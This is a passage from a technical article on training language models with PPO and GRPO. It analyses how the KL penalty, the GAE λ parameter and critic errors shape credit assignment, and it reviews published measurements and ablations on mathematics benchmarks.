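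Normalisation has a stronger effect in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Yao and colleagues show that when scores are 1 or 0 and a prompt's success rate is p, this changes the objective for that prompt from p to 2 arcsin √p. The reward part of the gradient is multiplied by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 3.3 at p = 0.9. A true KL term should not be rescaled this way, but it is also divided by the standard deviation if the program subtracts the KL penalties from the scores before normalising.

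If every response in the group is correct, the scores differ only in their KL penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the penalty coefficient β, so a penalty of any strength produces advantages of the same size. To avoid this distortion, Yao and colleagues compute the group advantage from the task scores alone and add each token's future KL penalties afterwards.

### A short reach and an uninformed critic

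Applying the KL penalty at every token matters most when λ is below 1 and the critic is poor. Suppose the critic predicts zero at every position, as an untrained one might. Consider the first token of a correct response, with 200 tokens still to follow. Let β = 0.05, R = 1 and every log-ratio be 0.1. Patel notes that GAE is linear in the rewards, so we can compute the task and KL parts of the token's advantage separately.

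| | Task reward | KL charged at every token | KL charged once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1 | about −1 | about −1 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.000035 | about −0.1 | about −0.000035 |

The KL penalty is 0.005 per token. For a token 200 steps from the end, the penalties add up to about 1 at λ = 1 and almost exactly offset the reward for the correct answer. At λ = 0.95, the reward has a weight of 0.95^200 in that token's credit, while the penalties start at the token itself and their weights add up to about 20. The KL part of the credit is then nearly 3,000 times as large as the task part. The KL part is larger for every token 47 or more steps from the end.

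The last column isolates the effect of spreading the penalty across tokens. When the program applies the whole penalty at the end, λ shrinks the penalty and the score by the same factor, so their relative weight stays the same. Spreading the penalty out changes that weight, because the estimator then includes nearby penalties and leaves out the distant score.

A penalty that is the same for every possible token at a position acts only as a baseline, so the harm comes from differences between the tokens' penalties. If one possible token has a log-ratio of 0.5 and another has −0.2, their own penalties differ by 0.035, while the difference between a correct and a wrong answer contributes only 0.000035 to either token's advantage. Training would pull the early tokens back towards the reference almost regardless of whether they led to correct answers.

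A critic can also predict task success exactly but leave out the future KL penalty. Suppose the policy has to choose between ending the response and writing another 1,000 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.1 each. In the objective, the penalty for continuing totals 5 units of reward, but at λ = 0.95 the estimator subtracts only about 0.1 from the credit of the token that begins the continuation. The same λ can therefore make the penalty far too strong or far too weak relative to the score, depending on what the critic has failed to learn.

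### The policy that the penalty makes best

So far we have credited the tokens of a given policy, but the penalty also changes which policy is best. Without the penalty, an optimal policy can put all its probability on a single highest-scoring response, whereas the penalty lowers the objective for concentrating probability this way.

Suppose the policy can take any distribution over complete responses. The effect on J of slightly raising the probability of a response y is

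R(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β

At the maximum, moving probability from one response to another can gain nothing, so this quantity must be the same for all responses. For some constant C that depends only on the prompt, then,

R(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] = C

and solving for π* gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and C = β log Z. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. Under the best policy, C is each response's reward minus its total KL penalty, so every response has the same net return, whether it is right or wrong.

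To see what this means for single tokens, we can work backwards from the end. Count R as the value of a finished response. The choice of the last token is then a small version of the same problem, with one token in place of a whole response, and the best achievable net return is again β times the log of a normalising sum. That number becomes the value of the state before the last token, and the same step gives the value of the state before it:

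V*(s_t) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s_t) · exp(V*(s_{t+1})/β)

The sum runs over every token a that could come next, and s_{t+1} is the text so far with a appended. The values V* are called soft values, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) treats them as lying between an average and a maximum. V* is close to the average score the reference would get from that state when β is very large, and approaches the best score the reference has any chance of reaching as β nears zero.

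The best probability for each token follows from the values on either side of it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, rearrange the recursion into an equation for the log-ratio, which for a terminal reward is

β · log-ratio_t = V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

Under the best policy, the KL penalty on each token equals the rise in value from that token. When we sum the penalties over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R − V*(s_1), where s_1 is the prompt. *TreeBoN* (2024), a paper on searching for good responses during generation, also gives this sum.

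### A two-token example

Suppose the model writes two tokens, each either A or B. The reference model gives each of the four strings a probability of 0.25. Only AA is correct, and it earns R = 1. The KL coefficient β is 0.5.

The soft value before the first token is 0.5 × log[(e² + 3)/4] = 0.477. After a first A, it is 0.5 × log[(e² + 1)/2] = 0.717, and the finished string AA has a value of 1. After a first B, no reward is possible, so the value is 0. The best policy writes A first with probability 0.807, and after an A it writes another A with probability 0.881.

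| String | Score R | Probability under the best policy | KL reward, token 1 | KL reward, token 2 | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.711 | −0.240 | −0.283 | 0.477 |
| AB | 0 | 0.096 | −0.240 | +0.717 | 0.477 |
| BA | 0 | 0.096 | +0.477 | 0 | 0.477 |
| BB | 0 | 0.096 | +0.477 | 0 | 0.477 |

Along the winning path, the first A has a KL penalty of 0.240 and raises the value from 0.477 to 0.717. The second has a penalty of 0.283 and raises the value from 0.717 to 1. A wrong token receives a positive KL reward because the policy now assigns it a lower probability than the reference does, and that reward exactly equals the fall in value.

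Every TD residual is therefore zero in every response, not just on average. With an exact critic, every token's advantage is zero at any λ, so training no longer changes the policy. Without the penalty, an exact critic's residuals average to zero at each state but can still be large in a single response. Here the per-token penalties cancel that variation.

The first A raises the chance of success from 0.711 to 0.881, so the task part of its credit is +0.170. The KL part is −0.170, made up of −0.240 for the token's own log-ratio and +0.070 because the expected KL penalty on later tokens is now lower. The two parts cancel, which is why the policy stops at a success rate of 71 per cent.

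At the start of training, however, the policy is identical to the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the first A's advantage of +0.25 comes entirely from the task. The penalty contributes nothing to the first update and grows only as the policy moves away from the reference.

This timing limits what the policy can learn from the dense reward. A log-ratio depends on two models' probabilities and not on the score, so the penalty carries no information about which tokens lead to correct answers until the policy has learned that from R. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rightly says that the reference policy can be viewed as a "constraint, regularizer, or shaping reward", but "shaping reward" applies only loosely. Strict shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas the penalty here lowers the best policy's success rate from 100 to 71 per cent.

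The log-ratios of an already trained model do contain task information, and researchers have used them as a dense reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning, and Rafailov and colleagues show that its log-ratios can be read as per-token rewards. Zhong and colleagues used those rewards in PPO, adding a multiple of the DPO model's log-ratio at each token and subtracting the usual penalty on the policy's own log-ratio. Starting from a Llama-3-8B model, their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.0 per cent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 19.5 per cent for standard PPO. The added term has a positive sign and comes from a different model, so the gain is evidence for dense task rewards and not for the KL penalty.

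### Whether the penalty favours short answers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes close to the intuitive view that the KL penalty must favour short answers because every token adds to it. It warns that a rare word gets a higher total penalty when the tokenizer splits it into more pieces, and mentions that some systems divide the KL by the length of the response.

However, an additional token in a word adds to the KL penalty only if the policy and the reference give it different probabilities. Suppose the policy gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.1. If the word is one token, its log-ratio is 0.693. If the word is three tokens and both models give each of the last two a probability of 1 after the first, the log-ratios are 0.693, 0 and 0.

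The argument that the gradient favours stopping early holds when the drift per token is fixed. At β = 0.05 and an average log-ratio of 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 per token, or one full unit of reward for every 200 tokens. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, its net return is −1 at 400 tokens and 0 at 200 tokens.

But the policy can also avoid the penalty by drifting less from the reference, and the optimal policy does so wherever drifting brings no reward. For example, if one correct response has 200 tokens and another has 2,000, π* multiplies the reference probability of each by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference. The total penalty is also the same for both, so the average penalty per token in the long response is a tenth of that in the short one.

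That total can be surprisingly small. If the reference solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and β = 0.05, the best policy solves it almost always. Its total log-ratio on any correct response is about log(1/0.01) = 4.6, and the charge is about 0.23, whatever the length. A policy with a log-ratio of 0.1 per token over 200 tokens has a total of 20 and pays more than four times as much. Most of that drift gained nothing on this problem. (In practice, one network has to handle all prompts, and a change that helps on one may cause useless drift on another.)

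The penalty at the best policy also falls mainly on tokens that change the chance of success. With such a small β, π* is close to the reference's distribution over correct responses. A token that raises the reference's chance of success from 1 to 10 per cent therefore has a log-ratio of about log 10 = 2.3. A token that leaves the chance unchanged, such as padding the reference would have written anyway, has a log-ratio near zero and adds almost no penalty.

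The penalty therefore pulls length towards the reference's length rather than towards zero, and training can lengthen responses even with the penalty. Suppose 80 per cent of the reference's responses to a prompt are 200 tokens long and succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent are 1,000 tokens long and succeed 60 per cent of the time. The average length is 360 tokens. Overall, 8 per cent of responses are short and correct, and 12 per cent are long and correct. At β = 0.05, nearly all of the best policy's responses are correct, and they keep this 8-to-12 ratio of short to long. About 60 per cent of its responses are therefore long, and the average length rises to 680 tokens.

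The reference's proportions can favour short answers. If the score requires an unusual style throughout, and the reference keeps up that style with a probability of about 0.905 at each token, a 100-token response meets the requirement with probability e^−10 and a 200-token response with probability e^−20. Under the best policy, the odds of a 100-token response over a 200-token one are then about 22,000 times what they are under the reference, where style doesn't matter. The intuition that a per-token penalty favours short answers is correct here, because the reward requires drift at every token.

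Part of the confusion may come from how people write the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues split it into a reward of β log π_ref at each token and a bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. The log of a probability is never positive, so on its own that reward looks like a penalty on every token. The entropy bonus is never negative, and when the policy matches the reference, the two cancel exactly on average. The average penalty on a response from an unchanged policy is therefore zero, whatever the response's length.

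Unlike the KL penalty, a true length penalty would make longer responses less likely even if the policy and reference model agreed on every token. If the program subtracted a fixed α per token from the score, the best policy would be proportional to π_ref · exp((R − α · length)/β). With α = 0.005 and β = 0.05, each additional 100 tokens would divide a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. Under the KL penalty alone, that factor is 1 for equally rewarded responses.

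When training on human preferences has made responses longer, a stronger KL penalty should therefore shorten them towards their original length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of this lengthening, raised the KL coefficient for that reason. If training has instead made responses shorter than the reference model's, a stronger penalty should lengthen them.

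## Measurements of what trained critics predict

The harm from a λ below 1 depends on how wrong the critic is about unfinished responses. Researchers can measure this error by having the policy finish a partial response many times and using the share of correct answers as an estimate of that prefix's true value. If 96 of 128 continuations are correct, the true value is about 0.75, and a good critic should predict something close to that.

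The sampled success rate is an estimate with standard error √(p(1−p)/K), where K is the number of continuations and p is the prefix's true success rate. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.125 for 16 continuations, 0.044 for 128 and 0.031 for 256. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out that feeding text back in does not restore the exact internal state of the generating program, which can add noise. The problem is worse for agents because restoring the text does not restore the files or web pages that earlier commands changed.

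Three teams have run this test on PPO critics for mathematics, and a fourth has compared a critic's predictions on right and wrong responses. All four used γ = 1, λ = 1 and a score of 1 or 0 in their main runs.

### Error against sampled values

In 2024, *VinePPO* reported the test on the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath, with 256 continuations at each reasoning step. It counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the sampled success rate. The critic's share of correct predictions started low and rose to about 65 per cent during training. The critic sometimes gave high values to prefixes from which the policy nearly always failed. Its errors grew towards the end of the response. *VinePPO* suggests that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory there, while later steps are more varied.

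In a second test, the critic chose among five possible next steps from the same prefix. For most of training, it picked the best one about as often as random guessing would.

Yet explained variance, the usual check on a critic, was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The two results are compatible because explained variance mostly measures how well a critic separates easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the values for half the problems average 0.9 and for the other half 0.1, and each step's value is 0.1 above or below its problem's average. A critic that predicts only the problem's average explains 94 per cent of the variance, even though it gives good and bad steps in the same problem the same value. *VinePPO* also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so differences between problems account for most of the variance in real data too.

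*VinePPO* replaces the critic with nine sampled continuations per step. It reached PPO's best accuracy on the MATH benchmark in about two thirds of the time with the 7B model, and in a third of the time with a 1.1B model. The paper attributes this to better value estimates alone, but the two methods also compute advantages differently. PPO at λ = 1 uses R minus the prediction, while *VinePPO* uses the change in sampled value across each step, which is equivalent to λ = 0 with steps in place of tokens. At a success rate of 0.5, the first quantity has a standard deviation of at least 0.5, while sampling noise in the second has a standard deviation of about 0.24. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping the noisy final score.

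### The direction of change

The most detailed measurements are in *TPPO* (Tracking-Value PPO). Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and took measurements at five checkpoints, 100 updates apart. At each checkpoint, the policy generated eight responses to each of 64 training problems. The team then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response, spaced evenly from 10 to 90 per cent of its length. This produced 5.9 million continuations across both methods and all checkpoints.

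They then measured how often the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value between neighbouring test points. The standard PPO critic's prediction did so 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last.

In one response, the policy correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 when a = 0, and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The chance of success, estimated by sampling, fell by 0.992 across that claim, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. With exact values and a final score of 0, the claim would get a credit close to −1 and the text after it a credit close to 0. With this critic, the text after the claim gets a slightly more negative credit than the claim does.

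Sampling noise pulls every critic's score towards 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. When a stretch of text leaves an intermediate success rate unchanged, two sets of 128 continuations will usually still differ slightly, in a random direction, so no critic can beat 50 per cent on those stretches. The team therefore also reports accuracy on changes larger than one standard error, although about a third of the stretches with no true change would pass that filter by chance.

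Noise can't explain a score below 50 per cent, but a critic whose predictions drift upwards through a response could produce one without having learned the opposite of the truth. If it predicts a rise on 70 per cent of stretches and only 40 per cent truly rise, it will be right 46 per cent of the time with no information about which ones rise.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a critic that outputs changes instead of levels. If a token is three times as common in continuations that succeed as in those that fail, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of success by three, taking a probability of 0.5 to 0.75. On a log-odds scale, that multiplication becomes an addition. The cumulative critic outputs one number per token, adds up all the numbers so far and converts the sum to a probability. It learns from the same final scores as a standard critic, and each number's training signal collects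 the prediction errors at all later positions. (Nothing forces the learned numbers to match the true ratios.)

To compare the critics fairly, the team froze the policy and trained all three critics on it. The loss was either squared error or cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting probabilities. The table gives the percentage of changes whose direction each critic predicted correctly, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

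| Critic | Loss | All non-zero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Squared error | 50.51 (49.15–51.79) | 51.19 (49.57–52.69) |
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 50.70 (49.29–52.13) | 51.14 (49.54–52.74) |
| Cumulative | Cross-entropy | 52.71 (51.67–53.77) | 53.94 (52.59–55.33) |

Neither standard critic is distinguishable from 50 per cent. The cumulative critic is, but only by a few points.

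The policies differed far more. With eight responses per problem, average accuracy over seven mathematics tests was 41.6 per cent for TPPO and 34.6 per cent for PPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, and 45.9 and 37.5 per cent on the 8B model. TPPO's gain over PPO was 10.1 points on Qwen3-4B with one response per problem, and 3.6 points on a small Llama model.

The team also varied the λ used for the policy's advantages, training with 1, 0.95 and 0 while keeping the critic's own λ at 1. They trained the critic alone for 200 steps first, and in the λ = 0 runs they computed credit for whole segments instead of single tokens. TPPO's final results were better than PPO's at all three settings.

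### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in the policy

The critics differ by only two or three points in accuracy about direction, but the policies trained with them differ by seven or eight points on mathematics tests. This is partly because the accuracy figure understates the difference between the critics. Noise shrinks the measured gap, and the figure counts a change of 0.01 as heavily as one of 0.99. The gap was also wider, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, when each critic trained alongside its own policy.

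Wang and colleagues report a larger difference when they compare each critic's advantages with reference advantages computed from the sampled values. TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's at those checkpoints. This difference is weak evidence about the critics, although it seems to match the policy gains better.

At λ = 1 the advantage is R − V(s_t). The cumulative critic's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so its advantage is positive in every correct response and negative in every wrong one, whatever the critic has learned. The reference advantage has the same sign unless all 128 continuations end the same way as the response, in which case it is zero, which counts as a mismatch. TPPO's score is therefore the share of test points at which at least one continuation ended differently from the response. The standard critic can score lower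 by predicting values outside the range from 0 to 1.

The paper also reports the share of stretches in which the sampled value changed at all, which roughly indicates how many outcomes were still undecided. The next table lists these shares alongside the gain in sign agreement.

| Updates | Stretches with a change, PPO (%) | Stretches with a change, TPPO (%) | Difference | TPPO's gain in advantage signs |
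|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 58.7 | 72.5 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 53.4 | 68.2 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 48.6 | 67.6 | 19.0 | 19.4 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so most of the gain in signs seems to come from the responses the two policies wrote. PPO's policy, unlike TPPO's, converged on responses whose outcome was decided early.

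A more plausible route to the policy gains is the size of the critic's errors. At λ = 1, the average squared advantage at a prefix with true success rate p is

p(1−p) + (V(s_t) − p)²

The first term is unavoidable luck in the outcome, and the second is noise the critic adds. If p is 0.5 and the critic predicts 0.75, the total rises by a quarter. If p is 0.98 and the critic predicts 0.5, the total becomes about 13 times as large. A poor baseline therefore does the most damage where the outcome is nearly settled and the tokens deserve almost no credit. By the end of PPO's run, about half of all stretches showed no change.

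Some other results fit this account. On competition problems outside the training set, the cumulative critic's predictions were closer to the sampled values at every position in the response. TPPO's policy gradients were smaller, and its policy stayed more varied. Changing only the standard critic's loss to cross-entropy, which also confines its predictions to the range from 0 to 1, recovered part of the gain. But no experiment improved the level of the critic's predictions without also changing how well they tracked the direction of change, so the explanation remains a guess.

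Random variation between training runs is probably too small to matter here. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8B base model three times with PPO and a pretrained critic, and the average scores differed by at most 0.9 points.

### Telling right from wrong, and ranking alternatives

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted a standard critic's predictions over the course of correct and incorrect responses. In the ten randomly chosen problems they show, the curves overlap until the last few tokens, then separate. They call this the tail effect and conclude that credit depends on a token's position rather than its contribution.

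The plots suggest this but don't prove it. Nobody sampled continuations from these prefixes, so the true values are unknown. Two responses to the same problem start with the same chance of success, and if one goes wrong only near the end, even an exact critic's curves would separate late. Credit should also vanish once a correct answer is certain, because the remaining tokens don't affect the outcome.

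*SPPO* replaces per-token predictions with a single prediction that the critic makes from the problem alone. Every token in the response gets R minus that prediction as its credit. On 200 problems, the predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the policy's actual success rate over 64 attempts. Their range was too narrow, from about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved to about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. Policies trained with this critic still averaged higher than those trained with a per-token critic, at 48.1 against 44.1 per cent for a 1.5B model and 58.1 against 56.4 per cent for a 7B model.

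In the comparison Wang and colleagues ran for *TPPO*, the *SPPO* method beat PPO on Qwen3-8B-Base by only 0.5 points with eight responses per problem, and lost by 0.1 with one. The models and data differed between the two papers, so the result is not a failed replication. It still shows why the gains need outside confirmation, since all four teams tested the standard critic in order to propose a replacement. To avoid favouring its own method, *VinePPO* tuned the settings on PPO and reused them unchanged.

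Shan and colleagues tested whether larger critics predict better. They froze the policy and trained standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, repeating each size ten times. The error hardly changed with size and varied widely between repeats. They attribute these results to the architecture, because a standard critic has to compute its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and complexity theory shows that some value functions need longer chains of computation. The theory covers specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't prove that mathematics problems need longer chains too.

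The alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The critic has to learn about the particular policy as well as mathematics. GPT-5, prompted without training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B generative critic. Larger trained critics had lower error.

They also tested how well the critics rank candidate segments. For each of 1,024 problems, they sampled eight segments from the policy and estimated each segment's value from 32 continuations. The table shows how often each critic gave its highest score to the segment with the highest estimated value.

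| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

This standard critic was clearly better than chance, unlike the one in *VinePPO*, and did better than the standard critics in *TPPO* did at predicting direction. One possible reason is that alternatives at the same point in a response share any drift in the critic's predictions, so the drift cancels when we compare them, but not when we compare an earlier prefix with a later one.

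In full training, accuracy averaged 51.9 per cent with the generative critic and 50.9 per cent over three runs of PPO with a standard critic. The generative critic roughly doubled the computation per update. Across the two papers, policy accuracy did not rise in proportion to critic accuracy. The generative critic's gain of 10 to 13 points in ranking accuracy came with one point of policy accuracy, while in the other paper a gain of two or three points on direction came with seven or eight points of policy accuracy.

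### What these errors do at each λ

At λ = 1, where the prediction is only a baseline, these errors add noise but no bias. The *SPPO* results suggest that a standard critic's token-by-token predictions help little at this setting, because a critic that never sees the response did at least as well.

With λ below 1, the errors can also bias the update, and tests of ranking are the most direct evidence of how badly. Of two alternatives from the same prefix, the one with the higher prediction afterwards gets more credit at λ = 0. If a critic picks the better of two segments 60 per cent of the time, training on its predictions would favour the worse one in the other 40 per cent. The mistakes are probably concentrated among pairs of similar value, where they cost least. (With only 32 continuations per candidate, some of them may be errors in the sampled values instead.)

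At λ = 0.95, the credit of a token far from the end comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, and none of the tests measures that scale closely. In a 3,000-token response, the test points in *TPPO* are 300 tokens apart. A critic could be right about the total change over those 300 tokens and wrong about most of the individual tokens, or the reverse. Shan and colleagues used segments of about 120 tokens. The steps in *VinePPO* are closest to the scale of a few dozen tokens, since each is often a single sentence or formula, and the critic ranked alternatives there little better than chance. Testing every token of the 3,000-token response with 128 continuations each would take 384,000 continuations, compared with 1,152 for nine test points.

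The measurements also come from models that are small by current standards. The policies in the critic tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and the critics had at most 14 billion. Almost all the tasks were mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

None of the four teams measured a critic trained with the KL penalty in the reward. *TPPO* and *SPPO* set the penalty coefficient to zero, Shan and colleagues removed the penalty, and *VinePPO* put it in the loss instead, with a coefficient of 0.0001. These critics were therefore trained to predict only the chance of success, while a critic in the standard recipe must also predict future penalties. The same test could cover those penalties if researchers also ran the reference model over every continuation and subtracted β times the summed log-ratios from the continuation's score.

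## Experiments that vary the discount, λ or the critic's training

With λ below 1, each token's credit depends on the critic's later predictions, and trained critics are often poor at telling good continuations from bad ones. Yuan and colleagues had this problem when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on competition mathematics. They set γ to 1 and the KL coefficient to zero, and gave a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Their main test was AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

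With common default settings, including λ = 0.95, PPO's performance fell as soon as training began and its responses became much shorter. It finished with a score of 5.6 per cent on AIME, compared with 41.9 per cent for Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), a version modified to fix this, with the same 8,000-token context.

### A length collapse with no KL penalty

The reward did not favour short responses, because the checker looked only at the final answer. There was no KL penalty to blame either. Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the critic's starting point. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a trained reward model, since both networks read a text and output one number. The trouble then builds up in four steps:

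1. The reward model has learned to score responses only at the end-of-sequence token. It tends to score unfinished text lower, and the shortest prefixes lowest of all.
2. As a critic, it therefore predicts a rising value along the response, even where the chance of a correct answer stays the same.
3. These rises make the TD residuals too high on average.
4. GAE adds up the residuals, which inflates the advantages. When the team plotted advantages against position, the earliest tokens had the largest positive bias.

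They conclude that training then favours early tokens, so responses get shorter. This also requires the critic's errors to give more credit to tokens that lead to an early ending. If every possible token at a position gets the same inflation, the inflation acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update.

With λ below 1, a critic whose predictions are too low does this. Suppose the model is partway through a problem. If it answers now, it is right 40 per cent of the time and scores −0.2 on average. If it works for another 2,000 tokens, it is right 60 per cent of the time and scores +0.2 on average. The critic wrongly predicts −0.9 at this point and continues to do so while the model writes out an answer.

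If the final residual is ten steps away, the token that begins the answer gets an average credit of 0.95^10 × (−0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.42. If the model keeps working instead, the critic's prediction climbs slowly, say from −0.9 to 0 over the 2,000 tokens, and the token that begins the extra work gets only about 0.01. Training therefore favours the early answer, although it is the worse choice. At λ = 1, the better choice would get more credit, with 1.1 for working longer and 0.7 for answering.

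This mechanism is inferred from the GAE formula, and nobody has isolated it experimentally. There is stronger evidence that the critic's starting point matters. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic on the observed returns before starting PPO. After this pretraining, the length collapse disappeared. *VAPO*, a later recipe from an overlapping team, reports the same collapse without the pretraining, with a final AIME score of 11 instead of 60.

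The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. The critic's loss fell quickly and then slowly, which the team interprets as learning first the range of the scores and then which tokens help. After 100 policy updates, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The team suggests that 150 steps overfitted the critic, but scores on science questions and programming problems hardly changed between 100 and 150 steps, so the evidence for overfitting is weak.

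### What the λ sweep tested

With the pretrained critic, Yuan and colleagues varied the λ for the policy's advantages and kept the λ for the critic's target at 1.

| Test (score in %) | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA science questions | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
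| Codeforces programming | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

Setting λ to 1 gave the worst result on every test. Even at λ = 0.99, nearly all the credit for early tokens in a long response came from the critic. So in this experiment, the critic's predictions were useful enough to outweigh the bias they introduced.

The paper also reports a run "without Decoupled-GAE", but never defines it. This run probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, rather than the 0.95 that plain PPO uses for both, because its scores on AIME and GPQA are identical to those at λ = 1. Only its Codeforces score differs (9.9 against 8.4). The scores listed for the full method closely match those at λ = 0.99, although the set-up description gives λ = 0.95 for the policy.

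On that reading, the 12.5-point drop on AIME comes from raising the policy's λ from 0.99 to 1. Both runs trained the critic at λ = 1, so the drop is not evidence for that choice. Only plain PPO trained the critic at 0.95, and it also lacked the pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the critic's λ from that of the pretraining.

GRPO scored 35.8 per cent on AIME at the same context length, above the 29.4 per cent of PPO at λ = 1. Neither method uses a critic's later predictions in the policy's advantages, but GRPO's baseline is the group's average score, while PPO's is the critic's prediction. Part of PPO's poor result at λ = 1 may therefore come from a noisy baseline.

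With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO scored 48.8 per cent on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9 per cent. The two methods were within a point of each other on the other two tests.

### Scaling λ with the length of the response

*VAPO* sets the sum of the weights 1, λ, λ² and so on equal to α times the response length L. That sum is about 1/(1−λ), which gives the rule λ = 1 − 1/(αL).

The main runs used α = 0.05, which gives λ = 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000. Compared with a fixed λ of 0.95, the rule therefore lengthens the reach for responses of more than 400 tokens and shortens it for shorter ones.

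At α = 0.05, the observed outcome's weight in the first token's credit, e^(−1/α), is about two billionths. Wei and colleagues extend the formula to other positions, giving the outcome a weight of about e^(−f/α) for a token whose distance from the end is a fraction f of the response. At the same α, that weight is above one per cent for the last 23 per cent of the response. In a response of 10,000 tokens, this covers 2,300 tokens, compared with 90 at a fixed λ of 0.95.

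Removing the length rule lowered the AIME score from 60 to 45. The opening tokens get practically none of the observed outcome under either setting, so direct credit from the outcome can't explain their share of the gain. More plausibly, the rule helps because it averages over predictions further ahead, about 500 tokens instead of 20 in a 10,000-token response. The critic may judge the effect of a whole passage better than that of a single sentence.

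The recipe has seven changes from plain PPO, and the team removed them one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| All seven changes | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without the raised upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
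| Without repeated sampling of each problem | 55 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

The seven drops add up to 123 points, but the full recipe beats plain PPO by only 55. The changes therefore depend on one another, and the table can't show how much each contributes on its own. The full recipe peaked at 60 to 61 in three repeated runs, so the larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

"Without decoupled GAE" may also mean something different in *VAPO* than in the earlier VC-PPO run, where both values of λ appear to have been 1. *VAPO* attributes the 27-point drop to the reward signal decaying as it travels back through the response, which can't happen if both values are 1. If the critic's λ was below 1 in the *VAPO* run, the drop supports training the critic on the full observed return.

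*VAPO* also beat DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that scored 50 on the same base model. But it adopted two of DAPO's improvements and added the imitation term, so the ten-point lead reflects the difference between the two full training methods.

### Segments instead of tokens

Gong and colleagues kept the pretrained critic but did not use its prediction at every token. In their method, λ reduces the weight only where a low-probability token starts a new segment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. The average score over four mathematics tests was 40.98 per cent with segments, 38.89 with a length-adaptive λ (α = 0.2) and 38.76 with λ = 1. GRPO scored 38.08 at 400 updates, before its training became unstable.

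The lead over λ = 1 also appeared with 4B and 14B models, and on programming and science problems. Every probability threshold the team tried on the 4B model, from 0.05 to 0.9, beat the baselines.

Their theoretical argument does not fully explain the gain. It proves that the upper bound on the bias falls as segments get longer, assuming for simplicity that all segments have equal length. In preliminary experiments, however, equal-length segments did not improve learning. The positions of the segment boundaries therefore seem to matter, and the theorem does not account for them.

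Gong and colleagues also compared their computed advantages with sampled ones. They generated 32 continuations from the start and end of each test segment and took the difference in success rate as the segment's true advantage. Their estimates correlated more strongly with this reference than ordinary GAE's did at any λ they tried. The reference gives every token in a segment the same value, so it can test whether a method values whole segments correctly, but not whether it credits the right token within a segment.

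### Evidence in favour of λ = 1

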